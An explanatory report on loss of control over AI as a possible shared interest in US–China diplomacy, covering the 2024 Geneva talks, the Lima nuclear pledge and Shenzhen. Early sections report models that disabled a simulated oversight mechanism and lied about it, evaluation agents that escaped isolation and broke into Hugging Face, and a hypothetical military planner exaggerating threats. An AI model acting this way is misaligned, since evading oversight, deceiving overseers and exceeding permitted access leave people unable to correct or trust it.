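# Loss of control over AI as a shared interest in US–China dialogue

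## Why losing control of AI could be a danger both countries share

Loss of control over AI means a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. Since 2023, officials, scientists and policy experts in the United States and China have offered this danger as a reason for the two countries to talk, even while they compete to build the most capable AI. They argue that neither country could wield such a system as a weapon and that it would threaten Americans and Chinese alike, so both governments could want to prevent it, whatever they think of each other otherwise.

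The United States and China also have other reasons to talk about AI. They worry about terrorists with better tools, accidents in a military crisis, trade, and each other. Officials tend to group all of this under "AI safety" or "AI risk", which makes it hard to tell which concern a particular agreement is based on.

### Four different dangers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Other researchers often borrow this definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents an earlier version of it alongside the one in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which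 has a lower bar and requires only that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained that the term remains "poorly defined to date", and on the loosest reading it covers even a chatbot that slips past one of its guardrails. Only the severe sense matters for diplomacy, because no government will negotiate over a chatbot's minor failures.

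Severe loss of control would require an AI system that can evade oversight and carry out long plans, that tends to use those abilities against people's wishes, and that someone has deployed where it can do damage, such as with access to cloud computers or a power grid. That tendency usually comes from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded getting the coin and going to that spot equally, and the agent had learned to go to the spot. In another experiment, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

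In February 2026 the experts behind that survey still judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of losing control, and that the relevant abilities had appeared only in rudimentary form in laboratories. An incident in July cast doubt on that judgement. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody lost control permanently, so the episode falls short of the severe definition, but it is the obvious real example of what people fear. Writers have since cited it in arguments about the US–China race, for instance in Pearls and Irritations'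 *The AI arms race is putting safety last*.

In misuse, by contrast, people do harm with an AI system that works as they intend. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has warned of large-scale AI-driven attacks on American banks, which would be misuse of this kind. Two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested a model's ability to carry out a similar attack. They told Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most cyber-capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active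 defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-guarded targets. But the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

AI can also cause accidents while people still control it. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* warns that as both armed forces use more AI and the time for decisions shrinks, a system could set off a conflict that nobody ordered. For example, a warning system might mistake an exercise for an attack and leave commanders five minutes to respond. They could switch the system off at any time, but they believe the warning. The *International AI Safety Report* classes failures of this general type as reliability problems, along with invented legal citations and wrong medical diagnoses, and treats loss of control separately.

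The remaining danger is AI that works exactly as the other side intends. Chatham House says that winning the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is seen as bringing a strategic advantage that rivals could not match, and losing it as an existential risk. Suppose one government used a model to break into the other's military networks at will. The victim might well call this misuse too, but it is a very different problem for diplomacy. Washington and Beijing can both want to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists, while neither can be expected to want its own best tools taken away.

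Controllable AI, which researchers also call intent-aligned AI, reliably does what its owner intends, whatever the owner wants. It would end the danger of misaligned systems escaping, but not the danger from a hostile state, and an obedient warning system could still misread a radar screen. Misuse might even get easier, especially with open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them and whoever has a copy is in effect the owner. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy.

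Misaligned behaviour can mean behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers or users, but the *International AI Safety Report* also includes behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of "society as a whole". In that wider sense, a model that robs a bank at its user's request is misaligned. Only the narrower sense is useful for asking what happens between rivals when AI obeys. Misuse and loss of control can also overlap, since somebody could deliberately instruct a system to escape human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

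### The shared-interest argument

The case for cooperation runs roughly as follows.

1. An AI system that escapes control harms its owner as well as the owner's rival.
2. Neither country can protect itself by restraint at home alone, because the system that escapes may be the other country's.
3. So each country gains if the other is careful.

An AI that escapes control endangers its owner as well as everyone else, whereas a working missile threatens only the people it is aimed at. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* uses this point to argue against racing. Supporters of a race want superintelligence because they expect it to give a decisive military advantage, but losing control of anything that powerful would be catastrophic for everyone, including its owner. This is a good argument about how much harm losing control would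 do, but it doesn't establish how likely that is. A government that thought escape very unlikely and defeat by a rival quite likely could accept the argument and still race.

The second step depends on how close the two countries are in AI capability. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the gap in benchmark scores had shrunk to around 3 percent by October 2026, the smallest on record. But in late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that the lag might reach nine months. If the leading country stopped tomorrow, the other would reach the same point in perhaps half a year, possibly with less care.

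American and Chinese officials should therefore each be pleased if the other country's laboratories get better at noticing when a model deceives its testers, which is unusual between rival powers. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, proposes that the two sides compare methods for testing models for extreme risks, including how to run "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. Singer would exclude some subjects, such as specialist biological knowledge that could itself raise the danger. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues more generally that Washington can cooperate on catastrophic risks "without giving up on vigorous competition".

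Loss of control gives the two countries a shared reason to negotiate only if both believe the danger is real, and experts disagree about whether it is. The *International AI Safety Report* describes some who think human extinction is a plausible outcome, and others who think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Governments can therefore find experts to support either view. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) noted at the time of the September summit that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. If a leader sincerely holds that view, the danger of losing control gives them no reason to negotiate.

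The argument also assumes that neither side expects to control the system better than the other would. If American officials trusted their own engineers but doubted China's, they would still fear loss of control, perhaps a great deal, but that would give them a reason to build the system first and slow China down. Chinese officials who trusted only their own engineers would reason the same way. Evidence that a government takes the danger seriously therefore does not show that it sees a shared interest, because it must also think its own laboratories could fail.

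Finally, the danger is shared only if the harm crosses borders. If a model wrecked only its developer's data centre, the developer's foreign rival would welcome it. The Hugging Face breach is some evidence that harm can spread, since the agents got out of one company's evaluation and into another company's systems. It is much weaker evidence for a disaster that spreads between countries and cannot be stopped, which nobody has seen. Writers who argue for dialogue often support this premise with examples of misuse. Singer, for instance, writes that a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen "can be misused to cause catastrophic harm anywhere". That is true and is a reason to cooperate, but it would also be true of AI that always obeyed, so it does not show that harm from a loss of control would cross borders.

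Even if all the premises are true, it is easier for a country to want the other side to be careful than to be careful itself, because being careful takes time. Whether each country would hold back depends on how much it trusts the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a lack of trust is the main obstacle, and that two governments that understood the danger would prefer mutual restraint to winning.

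### Who talks to whom

Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. In official talks, or Track 1, government representatives speak for their states and can make commitments on their behalf. Track 2 dialogues are between scholars, former officials and other private individuals, who have no official authority and so can try out ideas that serving officials could not safely voice. In Track 1.5 dialogues, serving officials meet with people from outside government.

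In April 2026, three American policy specialists spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing arguing that loss of control is a common problem and that AI "presents risks neither country can manage alone" (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026, *Ahead of Beijing*). They stress that they did not represent their government. They gave talks at two forums, which is unofficial (Track 2) work, but they also spoke with officials in side meetings.

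The chronology below includes all these levels. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are Track 2 meetings of scientists; most of the other entries are official. Official contact on AI increased sharply in 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the governments agreed at the Beijing summit in May to launch new talks, two years after the first ones in Geneva. China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first session was part of a round of trade consultations. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel during Xi Jinping's state visit in September. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, as *U.S. And China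 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park; Bletchley Declaration |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden–Xi summit, Woodside, California |
| 10–11 March 2024 | International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing |
| 14 May 2024 | US–China talks on AI, Geneva |
| 5–8 September 2024 | International Dialogues on AI Safety, Venice |
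| 16 November 2024 | Biden–Xi meeting, Lima |
| July 2025 | International Dialogues on AI Safety, Shanghai |
| 19 April 2026 | International Dialogues on AI Safety, London statement |
| 14 May 2026 | Trump–Xi summit, Beijing |
| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus, second edition |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue within the eighth round of US–China trade consultations |
| 20 September 2026 | US proposal for an AI incident alert system, New York |
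| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi's state visit, Washington; AI Dialogue and incident channel |
| 10 November 2026 | Bessent speech, National Committee on US–China Relations, New York |
| November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen |
| November 2026 (due) | Next round of the AI Dialogue |
| December 2026 (planned) | Trump–Xi meeting at an international summit in the United States |

### A test for each agreement

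One can find out how much of this rests on fear of losing control by asking whether the reasons for each commitment would remain if AI reliably obeyed its owners. A promise to warn the other government about agents that have broken out of a test would lose its main purpose, but the reasons for keeping attack tools away from criminals would all remain. Many real cases fall in between because officials lump the dangers together. Kelly and colleagues cite a newspaper profile of Bessent that described a standing effort inside the administration to watch for AI risks "ranging from runaway systems to catastrophic misuse". That effort would shrink but continue if runaway systems were not a risk.

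Joint statements only partly show governments' reasons, because governments leave some motives out of them. The former US officials in Chow's report defended AI safety talks partly because such talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Washington would still have that interest even if the control problem were completely solved.

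## The Geneva talks of May 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks ended without an agreement, and the two governments did not hold another formal AI dialogue until September 2026. American officials went to Geneva to discuss the risks of advanced AI, including loss of control, but by most accounts the Chinese officials wanted to discuss something else.

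### From Woodside to Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the talks at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their governments described the agreement differently from the start. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) said the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) also recorded an agreement to hold talks on AI but mentioned no risk from it. It listed AI with climate change as an emerging area of common interest, and with counternarcotics and law enforcement as a field for cooperation. It also reported that Xi told Biden that US export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". The Carnegie Endowment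 (2023), a Washington think tank, called the AI agreement a "modest deliverable" and found the Chinese version vaguer.

Xi may have been more worried in private. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, both seemed to understand that a technology this serious required some cooperation, but he thought "their level of urgency was considerably lower than ours" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

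Sullivan and Wang met in Bangkok in January 2024 and planned the AI dialogue for the spring. In the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024), an American official said that both sides wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The official added that, at the same meeting, Sullivan had defended the US policy of a "small yard, high fence", which means strict controls on a narrow band of the most advanced technology.

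American officials tried to keep AI safety separate from technology protection policy in Geneva. They told reporters that the talks would concentrate on risk and safety, especially in advanced systems, and would not lead to joint research. "Our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation," one said, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*, reported that the agenda included how each country defines "risk" and "safety", and that officials expected no joint statement. NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns* (2024) reported that the Americans would also raise concerns about Beijing's use of AI and what it might mean for US security.

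The Chinese foreign ministry announced a looser agenda, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed as technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item was broad enough to include export controls.

### The delegations and their readouts

Two officials led the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls, also attended. Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese side. His delegation included people from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission,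 the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

Each government published a readout, a short official summary of the meeting. The table compares the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) with the English version of the Chinese text in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). "PRC" stands for the People's Republic of China.

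| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Subject | Approaches to AI safety and risk management | Risks of AI, global governance and other issues of concern |
| What AI should be | Safe, secure and trustworthy, so that rich and poor countries benefit | Beneficial, safe and fair, with people put first |
| International rules | Keep building global consensus | A global framework and standards, with the United Nations as the main channel |
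| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open, as part of managing competition | Carry out what the two presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Both governments acknowledged that AI brings benefits and risks, but they had little else in common. Neither mentioned loss of control or AI that pursues its own aims. The White House referred to the risks of "advanced AI systems" only when recalling what the presidents had agreed at Woodside.

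The complaints are more specific, although Watson did not explain what misuse the Americans meant. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, noted this and described China's digital surveillance system. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy, guessed that Washington meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and was speaking partly to American voters in an election year. If that is right, the Americans were objecting to AI that did what the Chinese government wanted.

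### Two different conversations

Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times two years later that a large American delegation had arrived with high hopes. They said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Singer gives a similar account and adds that the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while Beijing had sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the controls lifted.

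Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of the institutions on both sides, complicates the point about staffing. It found technical expertise "sorely lacking in Geneva" and described the American team as generalist too. The published lists don't settle how much technical expertise either side had. China sent people from its technical ministries, but they may have been generalists, and the two American leaders held policy posts.

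Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that Beijing gave the lead at the Geneva talks to its America department rather than to the agencies that usually negotiate on AI governance. The newsletter infers that China saw the dialogue mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had seen earlier climate talks, whereas the Americans saw it as a specialised channel for managing AI risks. This would explain much of the mismatch between the two sides. A diplomat responsible for relations with the United States would be expected to raise China's largest technological grievance against it, regardless of their own views on loss of control over AI.

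### Safety proposals as a trap

As a further explanation, Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". In an essay for Asialink, Sullivan likewise called them "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk.

China had grounds to be suspicious of American warnings about AI in May 2024. The United States had revised its chip export rules several times in the previous 18 months, as Nextgov noted, and Biden had ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI. Reuters reported that month that the administration had preliminary plans to limit China's access to the most advanced AI models. When the leading country in AI warns that the most advanced systems are too dangerous, the country in second place can't easily tell whether the warning is honest or meant to keep it behind, because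 either motive could lead to the same proposal.

Sullivan also thinks Chinese officials found the danger remote. American companies were racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, while Beijing was steering its companies towards uses in manufacturing and other industries. Misalignment and loss of control therefore seemed "a bit abstract" to the Chinese, in Sullivan's words. This matters for the shared-interest argument because officials who thought only Americans were trying to build AGI could take the danger seriously and still conclude that it was up to the Americans to stop.

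Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was ever that indifferent. He argues that China fell behind because it lacked computing power, not by strategic choice. On that reading, the Chinese delegation may have understood the danger and played it down. But his evidence is recent statements by Chinese technologists, mostly from 2026, which reveal little about what officials believed in 2024.

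Some Americans suspect a trap too. They say Beijing has repeatedly won concessions by pleading that it is behind, and they cite China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era talks on cybersecurity. Singer, who favours dialogue, notes that in 2024 Washington rejected the idea of exchanging chips for safety commitments, and wants it to do so again.

Chinese accounts treat the export controls as the main obstacle to cooperation on AI and therefore a proper subject for the meeting. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University, who accused the United States of a tendency to "weaponize AI" to keep its advantage. In the same article, Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said the American officials' remarks before the meeting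 showed that hardliners would not change their attitude. The newspaper also ran an opinion piece headlined *US needs to abandon hypocrisy in AI cooperation with China* (2024).

Some Chinese scholars described the talks more favorably. In *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI*, Peng (2024) called Geneva "a good beginning" that demonstrated common interests. *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), by four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, recalled "in-depth discussions" of AI risks and global governance and did not mention any dismissal of American fears. The Chinese readout confirms that China's delegation raised US restrictions. The evidence of how it responded to warnings about runaway AI consists of recollections by four unnamed attendees and by American officials.

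### Why no second round followed

Neither government ended the dialogue after Geneva. Sullivan visited Beijing in late August 2024, and the Chinese readout, reproduced in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*, recorded an agreement to hold a second round "at an appropriate time". Beijing announced the agreement, according to the Phnom Penh Post's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*, which suggests that China saw some value in the talks. China-US Focus suggested that later rounds might include more senior officials and the defence departments.

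No date followed. Biden still had almost five months in office, so the change of president cannot fully explain the delay. Sullivan had the impression that Beijing saw AI talks as a longer-term process, which may explain some of it.

Biden and Xi met once more, in Lima in November, and agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. By then Donald Trump had won the US election. A reporter asked Sullivan whether the incoming administration had given any assurance that it would continue this work. "No, obviously not," Sullivan replied, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). A week after Geneva, a commentary from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that Trump might suspend the talks. Sullivan says he urged Trump's team to continue them but found it "far more laissez-faire" about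 AI and not particularly interested.

Asia Society attributes the lapse of the dialogue mostly to staffing. The channel depended on officials at the NSC and on a special envoy's post at the State Department, and neither the channel nor the post survived the transition. No agency with both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them had a stake in the talks, so nobody was left to keep them going. This explains how the dialogue could lapse without anyone cancelling it. Staffing is less convincing as the main cause, because the two presidents agreed on new talks in May 2026, when, by Asia Society's own account, neither government yet had the institutions it needed. The White House had become alarmed about what new models could do, and that seems to have mattered more than whether the institutions were in place.

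### Fear on one side, grievance on the other

At this stage the two governments did not share a fear of losing control of AI that was strong enough to be the basis for a meeting. The Americans raised that fear and complained about Chinese misuse, while the Chinese raised their grievance over chips. Singer wrote in 2026 that recognition of the most extreme risks was "no longer one-sided", which implies that it had been. Xiao, a Chinese specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise wrote in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety", 2026) that the two countries were beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety. The best evidence that Chinese leaders already shared the fear in 2024 is Sullivan's impression of Xi and Wang, but any concern they felt did not shape what their delegation did in Geneva.

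If AI had reliably obeyed its owners in 2024, both complaints would still have applied, both governments would still have wanted a line of communication, and the Americans would have lost only part of their agenda.

Defenders of the talks reply that the purpose of a first meeting is to learn what the other side thinks. American officials had promised only "an exchange of views", and the Associated Press reported that US technology experts hoped for a glimpse into Beijing's thinking. Sullivan concedes in the Asialink essay that Geneva had no significant results but says that the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work. This is a fair answer to the charge that the talks failed because they produced no agreement. But it does less to show that both sides feared losing control over AI, since the Americans apparently learned that Beijing did not share that fear. They also learned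 that Beijing gave little weight to warnings about runaway AI while Washington refused to discuss chips. The Biden administration could have used that knowledge in a second round, but it had been out of office for more than a year and a half when the next formal session took place.

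## Keeping humans in charge of nuclear and military decisions

In Lima on 16 November 2024, six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments announced the one-sentence agreement afterwards. A second understanding is more recent and less certain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in major military decisions. A government might make either pledge because it fears losing control of AI, but most of the reasons for such a pledge would apply equally to AI that always obeyed.

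### The Lima sentence

The White House readout says the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...". The Chinese readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the same words in English, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. By contrast, the two governments' accounts of Geneva had little in common. MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that supporting human control over nuclear weapons use was a new position for Beijing.

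The sentence does not mention AI, but both governments put it in a passage about AI. In the Chinese-language text by the Xinhua reporters Han Mo and Yang Yijun, it is part of a longer sentence on AI governance. A short English item, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), gives the meaning as "human control, instead of AI". Read literally, though, the sentence would also rule out a crude automatic trigger without AI. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, connected it with Russian sabre-rattling, a worry about what human leaders might do.

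The American readout also said that both countries should "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout omitted this and a clause about addressing the risks of AI systems. Later the same day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs included both points in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). So Beijing accepted the broader language too, but gave it less prominence than the nuclear sentence.

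The Lima statement consists of the points that appear in both presidents' accounts of their conversation, which each government published separately. The presidents signed nothing, and the statement is a political commitment with no legal force. A later leader on either side could drop it without breaking a treaty.

### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

The American wording of the Shenzhen understanding comes from Bessent's interview with CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three descriptions of the understanding that differ in scope. Bessent uses "SI" to mean AI. The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

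| Who | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision by AI, however small |
| Bessent | SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions, from start to finish |
| Bessent | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Only the start of a major operation |
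| Xi, in Xinhua | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | All AI, with no mention of military decisions |

Beijing's account of the meeting did not confirm Bessent's version. Xinhua presents human control as something Xi said the two countries should work towards. The only agreement it reports is that the two sides will draw up an action plan for their relationship. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account includes the same line from Xi and adds that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Neither account mentions military decisions. Xi had already used the phrase before Shenzhen, at the White House summit in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

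China's silence does not prove that Bessent was wrong. After Lima, too, the first Chinese readout left out the sentence on military AI, although Beijing had agreed to it. But that readout did include the nuclear sentence, in almost the same words as the American text, as one would expect if diplomats had settled the wording beforehand. No such matching text appeared after Shenzhen. Perhaps Xi agreed when Trump raised the matter, or perhaps he repeated his usual line about human control and the Americans took it as agreement to their own, more specific one. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted an hour. It also had to cover trade, Taiwan and several other subjects, so the presidents had little time to define terms.

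They could also have included the pledge in the written declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued the same day, which said that nuclear war must never be fought (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists the declaration's main points as reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI.

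The Shenzhen understanding has even less legal standing than the Lima statement because it rests on one American official's spoken summary. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Early warning, advice and "major" actions

A decision to use nuclear weapons comes near the end of a series of steps. Satellites and radars detect something, software classifies it, officers judge whether it is an attack, staff present the leader with options, and then the leader decides. The Lima sentence covers the leader's decision but leaves both countries free to use AI for early warning and for decision support, meaning software that assesses a situation and recommends what to do.

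These earlier steps can matter as much as the decision itself. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false and reported it as a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The Lima sentence would not stop either country from giving Petrov's job to an AI system, as long as a human leader made the final choice based on its report.

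The United States had already adopted broader language on its own than the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" would cover at least some early warning and advice.

Bessent's wording raises further problems. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds is "involved" but not in control. Nobody has said what counts as "major", either. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. These guns break the rule if humans must take part in "any" military decision, but are plainly allowed if the rule covers only the launch of a major operation. The narrower rule would also allow a swarm of armed drones to choose its own targets after a general has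 ordered the attack, though many people would say that AI was then making major military decisions.

Neither understanding provides for verification, and it is hard to see what could verify them. Satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show whether an officer weighed a recommendation or just clicked "approve". A government could also change the software overnight, and it could not safely admit inspectors, because detailed knowledge of a nuclear command system would help an enemy disable it. In Lima, according to the White House transcript, Sullivan said that arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while nuclear risk reduction is a "family of practices" for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. The Lima pledge concerns practices, which are much harder to count than weapons. The Lima readout welcomed the return of high-level military talks,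 and officers from the two countries could explain their procedures to each other. That might build some confidence, but each side would still have to trust the other's account.

### Error, misalignment and speed

How much the lack of verification matters depends on why a government would want a human in command at all.

A machine may be wrong, as the Soviet satellites were. Modern AI may be far better at telling a missile from a cloud, but nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train or test it on. A human can catch some of its mistakes, given enough time and another source of information. Making AI controllable would not remove this reason for keeping a human in charge, because an obedient system can still misread the evidence. Better accuracy would weaken it, and if machines came to make fewer mistakes than tired officers, the risk of error might even become a reason to remove the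 human check.

A machine may also act on aims of its own. Suppose an army trains a planning system in simulated wars and rewards it for winning. The system might learn that striking early tends to win, and then exaggerate a threat so that its commander approves a strike. This risk is the loss-of-control reason for the pledge, and by definition a controllable AI would not pose it. The Lima sentence gives limited protection even against this risk, because the commander would make the final decision using information the system had chosen.

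Delegating military decisions to AI can also speed up a conflict, even when every system works as intended. Suppose one navy sets its systems to jam any radar that locks on to its ships, and the other sets its systems to fire at the source of any jamming. Each order seems defensive to the admirals who gave it. If the two fleets met in the Taiwan Strait, shooting could start within seconds, before anyone in Washington or Beijing knew of the encounter. Requiring human approval would slow this down and give the two governments a chance to talk. Making AI controllable would not remove this danger and might make it worse, since commanders would probably delegate more to systems they trusted.

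The officials' public statements suggest concern about error and escalation more than misalignment. Sullivan presented the Lima sentence as part of the effort to avoid "mistake and miscalculation", although he also called it a step on AI safety. In the remarks AsiaOne quotes, Bessent stated the rule without giving a reason. Xi came closest to expressing a fear of losing control when he said that AI must always remain under human control, but that statement does not mention weapons.

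The reasons for keeping humans in command also differ in how much trust they require. A system that errs or pursues its own aims endangers the country that owns it, so that country has a selfish reason to keep a human in command whether or not its rival does the same. Slowing decisions down takes more trust, because each side might prefer that both go slowly, yet worry that the other's machines will shoot first while its own officers are still deciding. Verification would help most with this danger, which would remain even if AI systems were obedient.

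### Whether the pledge costs anything

Critics can object that neither government gave anything up in the Lima pledge, because neither meant to hand the decision to a machine. Sullivan came close to conceding this. When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, he replied that he did not believe there was "an imminent risk of that". The Biden administration had also already set its own prohibition in a national security memo the month before Lima, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

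If the objection is right, the pledge is also poor evidence that either government fears losing control of AI. Presidents do not let even loyal generals start a nuclear war on their own authority, because they want to keep that power for themselves. They would withhold it from a perfectly obedient machine for the same reason.

Sullivan replied that "you need to start somewhere". He saw a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in these fields. In Lima they did agree on something, even though China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months, according to GZERO Media. A reporter also reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a text from a conference in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether its position had changed. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," Sullivan answered,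 and left the reporters to draw their own conclusion. Beijing had apparently made a small but real concession by changing what it was willing to say in public.

The Lima sentence shows that the two countries could agree on a point where neither had to give anything up, but not that harder agreements would follow, and for a long time none did. In mid-2026 Asia Society still described it as their only concrete understanding on AI. It argued that when leaders endorse something without assigning an institution to carry it out, the result is "a channel, not a process". If Bessent's account is accurate, Shenzhen extended the idea from nuclear weapons to other military force, which would be the best evidence so far for Sullivan's view, but the account still needs Beijing's confirmation.

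The pledge may also become harder to keep. A government that fears a surprise attack on its capital has a motive to arrange for retaliation without its leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose, though by most accounts it kept duty officers in the chain. Distrust of the machine is one good reason not to automate retaliation further. AI that obeyed reliably would remove that reason and make delegation more tempting, because a leader could order it to retaliate under certain conditions and maintain that a human had made the decision in advance. The Lima sentence does not settle whether that would count as human control.

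### "Nothing to do with competition"

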